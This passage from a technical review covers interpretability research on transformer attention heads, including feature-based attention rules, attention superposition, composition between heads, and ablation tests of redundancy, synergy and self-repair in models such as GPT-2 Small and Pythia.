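*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* seeks statements that hold for any text. Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 Small. For each output feature, they looked for features of earlier tokens that promote it through the OV matrix, and for features of the current token that attend to those earlier features through the QK matrix. Each such pair gives a rule called a skip-gram. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.

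They then used the rules to predict whether a feature would be active. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though features in later layers needed more rules and the predictions were worse. This is encouraging, since a head has a vast number of possible pairs. But the test was fairly easy, because it compared the 100 texts on which a feature was most active with 100 on which it was inactive. This left out the weak activations in between, where a prediction is most likely to fail.

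Some rules depend on the absence of a word. "Montreal" is a Canadian city, but if it attracts attention without promoting "English", it draws attention away from words that do promote it. One feature in the first layer is active on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. Someone who labelled this feature from the texts on which it is active would write "ends of web addresses" and miss the exception, because those texts can't show what keeps it inactive. The paper estimates that from over a quarter to a majority of features have a distractor like "twitter", depending on what it counts. When the team added copies of distractor words to the start of real texts, the average strength of the first-layer features fell further with each copy.

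A few features depend on counts, such as one that tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times. Absence and counting rules capture some of the competition between positions that QK attributions leave out. But the rules are still based on the assumptions that one feature at each position determines where the head attends, and that the features that attract attention also determine what the head writes. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption has to be true.

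### From chosen prompts to ordinary text

HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues built, starts from a head instead of a prompt. It shows the texts where the head attends most strongly, sorts heads by measures such as how often they continue repeated phrases, and calculates QK attributions for any pair of positions the user selects.

Some heads are easy to understand from the labels of their features. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest pair term combines a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a head that continues exact repetitions would, but its matching is looser.

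The head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions is much harder to explain. None of the ordinary texts on which it is most active contains a multiple-choice question. In one example it helps classify a text's sentiment, and in another it is active in a dialogue between two speakers. It always copies content from the attended position, but the features that direct its attention are completely different each time. Those on the key side all seem to mark something as relevant, and those on the query side indicate that the model is about to use it.

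These relevance features are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Their directions alone would suggest that they are unrelated, even though they are almost interchangeable in this head. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general behaviour, but they aren't certain because they looked at only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test.

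The original finding about multiple choice was still correct. Steering on a single chosen prompt can show that a mechanism exists and affects the output there, but not how often the model uses it or what else the same heads do. Kamath and colleagues describe their cases as first attempts at applying the method, and it would be wrong to treat them as a representative sample of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

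Selection also matters, because researchers tend to publish the graphs they can read. Mazur and colleagues report that they inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. For ten of their experiments, people judged pairs of images without knowing which image came from the altered model. Similar records for language models would make it easier to tell whether the "Aunt Sally" and banana examples are typical.

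To get evidence that descriptions determine attention, a researcher would have to write down what a head does, use that description to predict where the head will attend in new texts chosen at random, and only then look at the attention patterns. The rules for GPT-2 Small come closest to this. Friedman and colleagues tested them on texts they had held back, but the rules predicted whether a feature would be active, not where the head attended. For the answer-selection head, Luger and colleagues say they would check every example in the dataset if they had a description to check against.

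## Attention behaviour and communication spread over several heads

Many neurons have several unrelated functions, which is why researchers moved from describing neurons to describing features. The same is true of many attention heads, so the single head may also be the wrong unit to describe.

Suppose a layer has two heads, but the model would benefit from five rules for moving information, such as "copy whatever followed this word last time". Each head might carry out parts of several rules, and each rule might need both heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, and they call one rule, together with the information it moves, an attention unit. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists some signs of it. Heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also handle acronyms, and an inspection of GPT-2 left more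 than 90% of its heads uninterpreted. These signs support the idea that one head does several jobs. A head could do those jobs alone, though, so the idea that one unit needs several heads requires separate evidence.

### Giving each feature its own mixture of heads

Anthropic's interpretability team looked for that evidence in *Progress on Attention*, an April 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues. It describes a multitoken transcoder. Like an ordinary transcoder, this learns features that reproduce a layer's output, but it can also move them between positions. An encoder calculates each feature's strength at every position. Each feature also has a head loading vector, a list of numbers with one for each head. The transcoder multiplies the heads' attention patterns by these numbers and adds the results to get the feature's own attention pattern. The numbers are the same for every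 text, unlike the head loadings that Kamath and colleagues calculate for one edge of one graph.

For example, suppose one head gives three earlier words the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.5 and 0.5. A feature with loadings of 1 and −1 on these heads has the pattern 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which neither head has. Jermyn and colleagues often found features roughly like this, with a positive weight on the current token and a negative one on the previous token, but they don't know what these features are for. Other patterns were easier to interpret. One feature attends to whatever is out of place in a sequence, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s.

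To measure superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. Some gap was to be expected because the restricted version had fewer options. But its features also linked apparently unrelated words much more often, and extra flexibility alone would not obviously explain the unrestricted version's cleaner patterns. They treat the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition and describe all of this work as preliminary.

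Units may also extend over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of two layers in an 18-layer model, both separately and together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same error, which they consider significant evidence that attention features extend across layers. But heads in both layers read the same residual stream, so their values could overlap even if the heads did different jobs.

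The multitoken transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original heads, so it can't explain why those heads attend where they do. The team therefore also tried to split the attention scores into units, each pairing one query feature with one key feature. If this had worked, each match between positions would have belonged to a single unit. When they limited each feature to one direction, they could not reproduce the attention patterns with a reasonable number of active units. About a thousand units that continue repeated text accounted for nearly all of the units' combined effect, however many others the team added.

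### Replacing a layer with thousands of narrow heads

He and colleagues let the replacement learn its own attention patterns. Their method, low-rank sparse attention, trains thousands of narrow heads to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Each can write in only one direction, and only a few are active at a time. In Pythia-160M, where each layer has 12 heads, they trained about 6,000 narrow heads per layer and allowed 64 to be active at each position.

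One of these units continues repeated phrases, but only when the next word is "you". If "thank you" has already occurred and "thank" comes up again, the unit attends to the earlier "you" and makes "you" more likely. Two of the original heads contribute almost equally to this unit, and both also continue other repeated phrases. A description of either original head would therefore cover about half of this unit, along with parts of many others.

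He and colleagues measured how often units are spread over several heads by counting how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit's output. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. By this count, about half the units are spread over several heads, but the paper's main text gives a figure of about 25%. The 90% threshold also makes spreading look more common, because a unit that gets 89% of its output from one head counts as needing two.

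The team had less success in dividing the queries and keys. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 narrow heads shares one pair of query and key matrices, so the heads in a group attend identically and differ only in what they copy. The imitation was much worse when these matrices were narrower than those of the original heads. He and colleagues suggest that some units may need many dimensions to decide where to attend, because a head that continues repeated phrases has to recognise many different words.

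They also tried keeping the original heads' query and key matrices and learning only what each narrow head copies. This left 12.4% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3% when the narrow heads learned their matrices from scratch. Learning new attention patterns therefore helped only a little, which suggests that the original heads may be a better guide to where information moves than to which information moves.

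### Splitting the weights themselves

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) divides up the original network's weights, an approach called parameter decomposition, whereas transcoders and replacement heads are separate networks that imitate the original. The team trained a language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters, then wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and doubles the second is the sum of two subcomponents, one for each coordinate.

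There are endless ways to split a matrix, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each position in a text. The training procedure favours splits where the model needs few subcomponents and where removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. There are too many combinations to test, so the procedure tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most. The finished decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position.

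The model stores the query matrices of a layer's six heads as one matrix, so a single subcomponent can act in all six heads. Most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head. This is only weak evidence that they have the same function in each, so Braun and colleagues also worked out how query and key subcomponents combine.

Apart from the remainder, a head's attention score is again a sum over pairs, but of subcomponents instead of features. A query subcomponent with strength s and a key subcomponent with strength t contribute s × t × m, where m measures how well their outputs align in that head. Because of rotary position encoding, m also depends on the distance between the query and key positions. For example, if s is 2 and t is 3, the pair adds 3 to the score when m is 0.5 at a distance of one token, and 0.6 when m is 0.1 at a distance of five tokens.

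The paper measures m and the whole product separately. *Static interaction strength* is a rescaled version of m. It comes from the weights except for its sign, which depends on data because two negative strengths raise the score just as two positive ones do. *Data-dependent interaction strength* is how much a pair contributes on a particular text. The model's second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, so there are only 720 pairs for each head.

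Braun and colleagues used these measures to trace how the second layer attends to the previous token. One head in that layer puts about 60% of its attention on that token, and several others put a substantial share on it. They started with the query and key subcomponents that have the largest weights. The model needs the query subcomponent at 96.7% of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8%, so describing the texts on which it needs them would give almost no information.

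The two subcomponents make sense only as a pair. In several heads, their static interaction strength is high at short distances and low or negative at longer ones, which suggests that they direct attention to recent tokens. Two experiments confirmed this. When the team ablated query subcomponents one at a time, only ablating the one in this pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. When they subtracted the pair's contribution from the attention scores on sample texts, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been high.

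Each head's OV matrix reads the information it copies from a small part of the residual stream. For the five heads that seem to be involved, these parts overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. The heads therefore seem to share a rule about where to attend but copy different information, perhaps because one head is too narrow to copy everything. Braun and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

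A subcomponent's role can depend heavily on its partner. The same query subcomponent also lines up with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Another query subcomponent is strongly active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters in phrases like "it is" and "there are" and not in "she is", because the key subcomponents it lines up with are active on words like "it" and "there". Its strength at a verb therefore isn't enough to tell whether it matters there, since that depends on an earlier position.

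The decomposition is only partly faithful to the model. Removing random combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84. A 160-step search for damaging combinations found some that made the output completely unlike the original. Braun and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but the result still means that the model uses some of the parts labelled as unneeded. The evidence also comes from one small model.

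### How heads in different layers are linked

None of this explains how attention in one layer depends on attention in another. Elhage and colleagues identified three ways an earlier head's output can affect a later head. It can enter the later head's keys or queries, which changes where that head attends, or its values, which changes what it copies. They called these key, query and value composition.

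*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives examples of all three kinds of composition in GPT-2 Small. Key composition links the two heads that continue "James Bond", because what the first head writes at "Bond" enters the later head's key. The other two kinds occur in the sentence about John and Mary. One head detects that "John" has occurred twice, and inhibition heads copy this information to the end of the sentence (value composition). Their output then enters the query of a name-copying head (query composition), so that head attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

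The effects on a score can be separated exactly. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, splits each position's vector into what the earlier head wrote and everything else. If the attending position holds x + u and the candidate position holds y + v, where u and v are what the earlier head wrote, then:

score = xᵀWy + xᵀWv + uᵀWy + uᵀWv

Here W is the later head's QK matrix. The term xᵀWv is key composition, uᵀWy is query composition, and uᵀWv depends on the earlier head's output at both positions.

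In 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score to find such links from the weights alone. To compute it, they multiply the matrix with which one head writes by the matrix with which the other reads, then divide the size of the product by the size of each matrix. The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If one head wrote in a single direction and the other read from a single direction, the score would be the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. Directions 45 degrees apart would score 0.71.

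The score was useful in toy models, but Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 Small did not reliably score higher than random pairs. One possible reason is that the score averages over many directions. Wang shows that the squared score is a weighted average of the squared cosines between each direction the earlier head writes to and each direction the later head reads from. Suppose each head uses 64 directions equally and the two heads share exactly one. That direction adds 1/64 × 1/64, or 0.0002, to the squared score. But random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions already give an average of 1/768, or 0.0013, so even a perfectly shared direction would be hard to notice.

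Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each writing in one direction, and scored the parts separately. In the example, the part that writes in the common direction would have a squared score of about 0.016, or 12 times the chance level. In GPT-2 Small, one part of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. Removing the highest-scoring part of an inhibition head generally reduced the name-copying head's preference for "Mary" by 7–14%, but it made little difference for one of the four inhibition heads.

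These channels have one or two dimensions, but Merullo and colleagues found them only for query and value composition. Key composition may need more dimensions in this case, because the earlier head has to record which of thousands of possible words came before.

### Which links a model uses on a given prompt

A channel in the weights may carry nothing on a particular text. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), traces the channels a model uses on one prompt with a method called ACC++. They choose a head and the two positions it links, then split the vector at each position into what each earlier component wrote there. They also split the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions. Each combination of an earlier component and a direction is a candidate signal. They estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight,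 then remove candidates, starting with the most important, until the weight falls below a threshold. Because they calculate the weight after softmax, the method accounts for competition between positions, unlike QK attributions from features.

Most of the signals they found use a single direction. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, their circuits in GPT-2 Small average 85 nodes and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for Franco and Crovella's earlier method.

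One head can also do the same job using different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and the name-copying head then attends from "to" to "Kelly". This can't work when the right name comes first, so the name-copying head then relies on more general signals about parallel structure. The description "copies the name that occurs only once" fits both cases but does not specify which signals the head depends on.

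Franco and colleagues used a language model to label the signals and to judge whether the labels fitted. The labels fitted the strongest examples significantly better than random texts for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, but for only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The method also can't trace what causes an MLP layer to write a signal, so the circuits it finds can leave out earlier steps.

### Communities of heads

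Wang's communication map resembles Simon's chart of who talks to whom. The map records the composition score for every possible connection between heads, neurons and the matrices that handle the model's input and output. GPT-2 Small has about 630 million such connections.

The map suggests another reason why composition scores were hard to interpret. In an untrained model, nearly all pairs of heads score close to chance. In trained GPT-2 Small, 55% of pairs score significantly above chance for key composition and 34% score significantly below it, so a score above chance is too common to single out a pair. Wang instead compares each pair with others that have the same type of composition and are the same number of layers apart. This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links between heads.

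For all the heads that continue repeated phrases, the strongest key-composition link comes from a single head, which was already known to attend to the previous token. Merullo and colleagues could not find a narrow channel for this kind of link. Both results make sense if the link uses many dimensions, since Wang's score counts them all together.

Wang used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the heads into five communities with many internal links. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the known induction heads (the heads that continue repeated phrases). To test its importance, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can predict the copy only by looking back at the original, so its improvement on the copy measures how well it continues repetitions. Wang then ablated groups of heads by fixing what each head copies at its average value:

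| Heads ablated | Share of the improvement lost |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The whole community of 30 heads | 94.7% |
| 30 random heads from the same layers (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

Some of the other 25 heads must help to continue repetitions by a route that bypasses the five induction heads. Ablating the five left 39.2% of the improvement, and ablating the 25 as well reduced it to 5.3%. If the 25 only supplied the five, ablating them too would have had no further effect. Wang calls them redundant machinery and says that they do almost nothing individually. The comparison can't show whether they normally contribute by this other route or do so only when the five induction heads are missing.

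Wang tested only this community, because its function was already known. The other four are untested and may not correspond to anything the model does. The map shows the connections that the weights make possible, not the ones the model uses on real text.

Wang also used the map to choose two directions in the residual stream that seem to carry information about position. Deleting them removed 82–96% of the improvement on repeated text in six models. Wang concludes that these two directions carry the models' ability to copy from earlier text. However, deleting them also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats per token in GPT-2 Small and by 8 to 10 nats in three Pythia models. These increases are large, so the directions can't be used only for copying.

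### Relations between the new units

Changing the unit of analysis turns some relations between heads into properties of one unit. Two heads in Pythia-160M together predict a repeated "you". This is a relation between the heads, but in low-rank sparse attention a single unit does it. The unit's description also determines more about attention than a head's label usually does, because it specifies which earlier word the unit attends to. It can do so only because it describes a pair of positions. In parameter decomposition, the relation between positions is still separate from the parts, since it depends on how query and key subcomponents align.

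The new units are also related to one another. When He and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "36+62=", three units copied information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, so the model can identify the number from the three units together but not from any one of them. Subcomponents can also overlap. In the model that Braun and colleagues studied, two key subcomponents both help to detect phrases like "it is", so removing one might have little effect while the other remains.

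Links between layers are the least understood. When He and colleagues looked for query and key composition between their narrow heads, they did not find any, and Braun and colleagues have not yet studied how subcomponents interact across attention layers. The link from a previous-token head to an induction head is clear between whole heads, but it still lacks a description in terms of these smaller units. Finding one could be difficult because Pythia-160M has about 6,000 narrow heads in each of its 12 layers, which gives more than two billion pairs of heads in different layers.

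## Ablation experiments on whether effects add up

Wang found 25 heads in GPT-2 Small that had almost no effect individually but a large effect once five induction heads were missing. Researchers can test for such dependence by ablating parts separately and together, then comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. If the two are equal, the effects are additive, and one number per part is enough to predict the effect of removing any group. Wimsatt's condition that parts neither help nor hinder one another then holds, at least for the measured behaviour. If the two differ, the parts depend on each other, but researchers can easily misread how.

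### OR, AND and XOR

Suppose an OR network outputs 1 if part A or part B is working, and an AND network outputs 1 only if both are. The parts are redundant in the OR network, because either is enough, and synergistic in the AND network, because neither has any effect without the other. The table shows how much the output changes when an experimenter removes parts from the intact network or adds them to a network that has neither.

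| Change | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |
| Add A | 1 | 0 |
| Add B | 1 | 0 |
| Add both | 1 | 1 |

When the experimenter removes parts, the separate effects in the OR network sum to 0 and the joint effect is 1, while in the AND network they sum to 2 and the joint effect is again 1. Adding parts to an empty network swaps the two sums. A joint effect below the sum is therefore a sign of mutual need if the experimenter started from the intact network, and of redundancy if they started from the empty one. Published studies use both baselines, so a reader has to check which one a study used before accepting its use of "redundancy" or "synergy".

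Testing parts in pairs can also miss their joint effect. Suppose a network has three parts, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1 (three-way XOR). The experimenter ablates a part by replacing its value with a coin flip, and measures the average squared error of the output. With all three parts ablated, the output is wrong half the time, so the error is 0.5. Restoring one or two parts leaves the error at 0.5, because any remaining coin flip makes the total equally likely to be odd or even. The error falls to 0 only when all three parts are restored. An experimenter who started from the fully ablated network and restored each part and each pair would therefore measure no effect.

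Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that several standard scores for the interaction between two parts are zero for this network. Other standard scores divide the three-way effect among the pairs, giving values of plus or minus 1/4 that look like ordinary interactions between two parts. The proof covers cases like this one, with no effects below the third order, and they do not claim that pair scores always fail.

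Ablations that start from the intact XOR network would reveal some dependence between the parts, because ablating any one part raises the error to 0.5 and ablating the others as well leaves it at 0.5. But ablating the parts of a three-way AND produces the same pattern, so the experimenter still wouldn't know which function the network computes.

The only complete test is to ablate every combination of parts. Ten attention heads have 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2 × 10⁴³, so experimenters must either study a few parts exhaustively or have some reason to pick particular groups.

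### Backup heads and self-repair

Much of the evidence comes from sentences like the one in which John and Mary go to the store. Researchers call the task of completing these sentences indirect object identification (IOI), because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". They usually measure success by the margin, the model's pre-softmax score for the right name minus its pre-softmax score for the repeated name. A margin of 2.57 means that the model assigns "Mary" about 13 times the probability of "John".

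In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the heads that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. They called the three heads that do most of the copying "name-movers" and the heads that take over from them "backup name-movers." When the team ablated the name-movers, some heads that normally work against the right name also had a weaker effect.

McGrath and colleagues found something similar in 2023 in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind. When they ablated one layer, other layers compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda looked for such self-repair across a range of models and found that it was usually imperfect and varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Part of it came from normalisation, which can enlarge the other contributions when one is missing, and part from a small number of neurons that normally oppose a head's output and do so less when the head is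 ablated. Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call Rushing and Nanda's study the most systematic on self-repair so far, but disagree that a single mechanism is unlikely.

Aaron Mueller argued in 2024 that such cases expose a general weakness in how researchers look for causes. Nearly all ablation experiments use a counterfactual test, in which a part is a cause if the output would have been different without it. When two parts are each sufficient for the output, removing only one leaves the output unchanged, so neither qualifies as a cause. The first half of the OR column in the table shows this result.

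### Removing the main heads together with their backups

One remedy is to remove the main heads first and then ablate the others. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, setting the heads' outputs to zero. The table shows how far the margin fell from 2.57, its value in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
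|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all three name-movers reduced the model's margin by only about a tenth. Removing the name-movers and backups together reduced it by half, almost twice the sum of their eleven separate effects. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum, though Gong and colleagues report the ratio only as approximately 1.

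Because these experiments removed parts from the intact model, a joint effect above the sum indicates redundancy. The redundancy is almost entirely between the two groups. Within each group, the joint effect is close to the sum or a little below it, so testing only combinations of name-movers, or only combinations of backups, would have missed the redundancy. The effects of removing each group separately add up to 0.58, and the other 0.72 of the damage appears only when both groups are removed.

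The documented backups account for only part of the compensation, since removing all eleven heads still leaves a margin of about 1.27. Gong and colleagues also measured how much each head's output adds directly to the margin. In the intact model, the name-movers add 2.52, the backups add 0.57 and the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. After the name-movers are removed, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The other 133 heads therefore account for slightly more of the compensation than the eight documented backups.

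Part of this shift could be a side effect of normalisation, because each head's contribution depends on how the final step rescales the vector. Gong and colleagues checked this by fixing the rescaling at its values in the intact model, and the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much. In another test, they removed the name-movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the change in the backups' output does some of the repair.

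Gong and colleagues also prove that ordinary records of single components can fail to identify a backup. Suppose a network's output is

output = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if the main part is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula. While the main part is present, the output is 1 whatever b and n are. Ablating either of them changes nothing, and so does adjusting either one slightly. Once the main part is missing, ablating b reduces the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

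In the intact network, b and n have the same activation, the same response to small changes and the same ablation effect, so nobody could tell from these descriptions which component is the backup. Two networks can therefore share all these descriptions and still differ in how their parts depend on each other, just as the matching and swapping networks shared their features but differed in attention.

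To find backups, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grew when the name-movers were missing. This ranking placed a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best standard method they tried on the intact model did so 66.5% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage, the documented backups ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

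However, the intact model contains more evidence of real backups than of the component in the proof. Heads that attend strongly from the end of the sentence to the right name tend to be backups, and ranking heads by this alone succeeded 96% of the time. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name-movers succeeded 93% of the time. Both measurements come from running the model normally, without ablation. But the first describes a relation between positions and the second a relation between heads, and to use either, a researcher has to know what the name-movers do or which heads they are.

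The method performs less well beyond this one circuit. Gong and colleagues tested it on four groups of heads, with three forms of prompt each, and compared its scores with direct measurements of how much repair each head did. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

### Adding ten heads back in every combination

Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the same circuit: three name-movers, four inhibition heads, an induction head, a head that detects duplicate tokens and a head that attends to the previous token. Under the paper's general definitions, the experiment starts with a model in which average values replace the outputs of all ten heads, and measures how much the margin rises as the original outputs are restored. But the description of this experiment could also mean that heads were removed from the intact model, which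 would reverse the meaning of the results.

Restoring heads one at a time to an ablated model makes the figures easier to understand. Each inhibition head raises the margin by 0.22 to 0.47. Of the three name-movers, which do most of the copying in the intact model, one raises the margin by only 0.15, and the other two lower it by 0.05 and 0.24. One would expect this if the inhibition heads, whose output steers the name-movers away from the repeated name, were still missing.

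The same heads can have much larger effects when combined with certain other heads. The name-mover that lowers the margin by 0.24 alone raises it by 0.78 in its most favourable combination. The previous-token head lowers the margin by 0.02 alone and raises it by 0.44 at best. A researcher who measured each head only on its own would have ranked both near the bottom.

Aghilar and colleagues also scored every pair of heads by comparing the pair's joint contribution with the sum of its separate contributions, for each of the 256 combinations of the other eight heads. The largest excess is the pair's synergy and the largest shortfall is its redundancy. These labels are correct when heads are restored to an ablated model. On average, the induction head and an inhibition head have a synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003. The duplicate-token head and the induction head have no synergy and a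 redundancy of 0.226. Both results fit the known circuit, in which the inhibition heads need the information that "John" has occurred twice, and either the duplicate-token head or the induction head can supply it.

Pairs of name-movers are harder to classify. Their average synergy is 0.272 and their average redundancy is 0.165, although the paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as mostly redundant. A pair can have both because each is measured at a different combination of the other heads. Two name-movers may substitute for each other in one combination and depend on each other in another, so even a complete table of pairs would not fully describe how these heads work together.

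The measures pick the most extreme of many combinations, so a large score does not mean that two heads usually interact strongly. A single head's redundancy is its contribution alone minus its contribution in the least favourable combination. One name-mover has a redundancy of 1.37 because returning it to a certain combination lowers the margin by 1.21. A merely redundant head would add nothing in its worst combination, so a head that lowers the margin there must be doing something else, such as copying the wrong name. The eight documented backups were not among the ten heads, so they kept running throughout and may have made some of the contributions look smaller.

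### Joint effects below the sum in a model of cells

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ran three-way ablations on Geneformer, a transformer that uses genes as tokens and was trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. He chose eight groups of three sparse autoencoder features, mostly features with the same biological label, such as cell division. In 200 cells, he removed the features in each group from the intact model one, two and three at a time and measured the effect on features near the end of the network.

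Removing three features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases. The joint effect was about equal to the sum in 5.8% of cases and larger in only 0.14%. On average, it was 59% of the sum for three features with the same label, compared with 74% for pairs. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no logic gates that require several of these features at once.

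The conclusion does not follow, because the baseline was the intact model. From that baseline, removing the parts of an AND gate also gives a joint effect below the sum of the separate effects, while removing redundant parts gives one above it. The features in each group quite likely needed one another, since one came from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. If the first affects the output through the second, and the second through the third, then removing any one of them has the same effect as removing all three. The joint effect would be half the sum for two features and a third of it for three, so the ratio would fall, as Kendiukhov observed. Removing a third feature after the other two would add little, which he also observed. One could still call the features redundant in the sense that they carry the same information at different depths, but none of them could replace another.

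Another problem is that Kendiukhov adds up the sizes of the separate effects and ignores their signs. If one feature raises a target by 1 and another independently lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing, but the sizes of the separate effects add up to 2. The method would count this as a joint effect far below the sum, even though the effects are additive. The experiment still suggests that backups like those in the IOI circuit are rare among these features, because they would have produced joint effects above the sum.

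### Synergy without ablation

Synergy can also be defined without ablation. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used a measure from neuroscience that requires only a model's normal activity. They recorded the length of each attention head's output vector while the model generated 100 tokens in response to a prompt, then measured how well the activity of two heads at one token predicts their activity at the next. Information that either head provides alone is redundant, while information available only from both together is synergistic. For example, if a lamp is on when exactly one of two coins shows heads, neither coin alone helps to predict whether the lamp is on, but the two together determine it.

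In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, heads in the middle layers had the most synergistic relations, and heads in the early and late layers had the most redundant ones. The team found the same pattern among the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, the blocks that the model switches on for particular tokens. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

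The team then ablated parts of each model, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' predictions more than ablating parts in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones.

These experiments show that the parts with high synergy scores are important, but not whether their effects add up, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did not compare joint effects with sums of separate effects. The difference between ablating the most synergistic heads and ablating random heads could also be due to where the heads are, since the most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers while random heads are spread over the whole model.

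The measure also differs from the synergy of an AND gate. It tracks only the length of each head's output vector, a simplification Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, so two heads can seem redundant because they are active at the same moments, even if they write quite different information. And a statistical relation between two heads doesn't show that any later part of the model uses their outputs together.

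### Is self-repair a response to damage?

Ahmad and colleagues think that "self-repair" is usually a fixed relation between two parts that already operates in the intact model and is only revealed by ablation, although the term suggests that the network detects damage and reacts to it.

The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The experiments varied the core's value by a "dose" rather than deleting the core. A dose of 1 leaves the core at its normal value for the statement, −1 gives it the value it has for the partner, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose, the experiments measured how much later parts of the network contributed to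 the right verdict.

For most of these parts, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A part with a baseline of 0.5 and a slope of −1 contributes −0.5 in the intact model, where the dose is 1, so it works against the right verdict. Ablating the core reduces the dose to 0 and raises the part's contribution by 1, to +0.5. The part responds to the core's signal in the same way at every dose, but an experimenter who saw this rise might conclude that it had begun to compensate for the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues call parts with a negative slope counterweights, and parts with a positive slope, which reinforce the core, relays.

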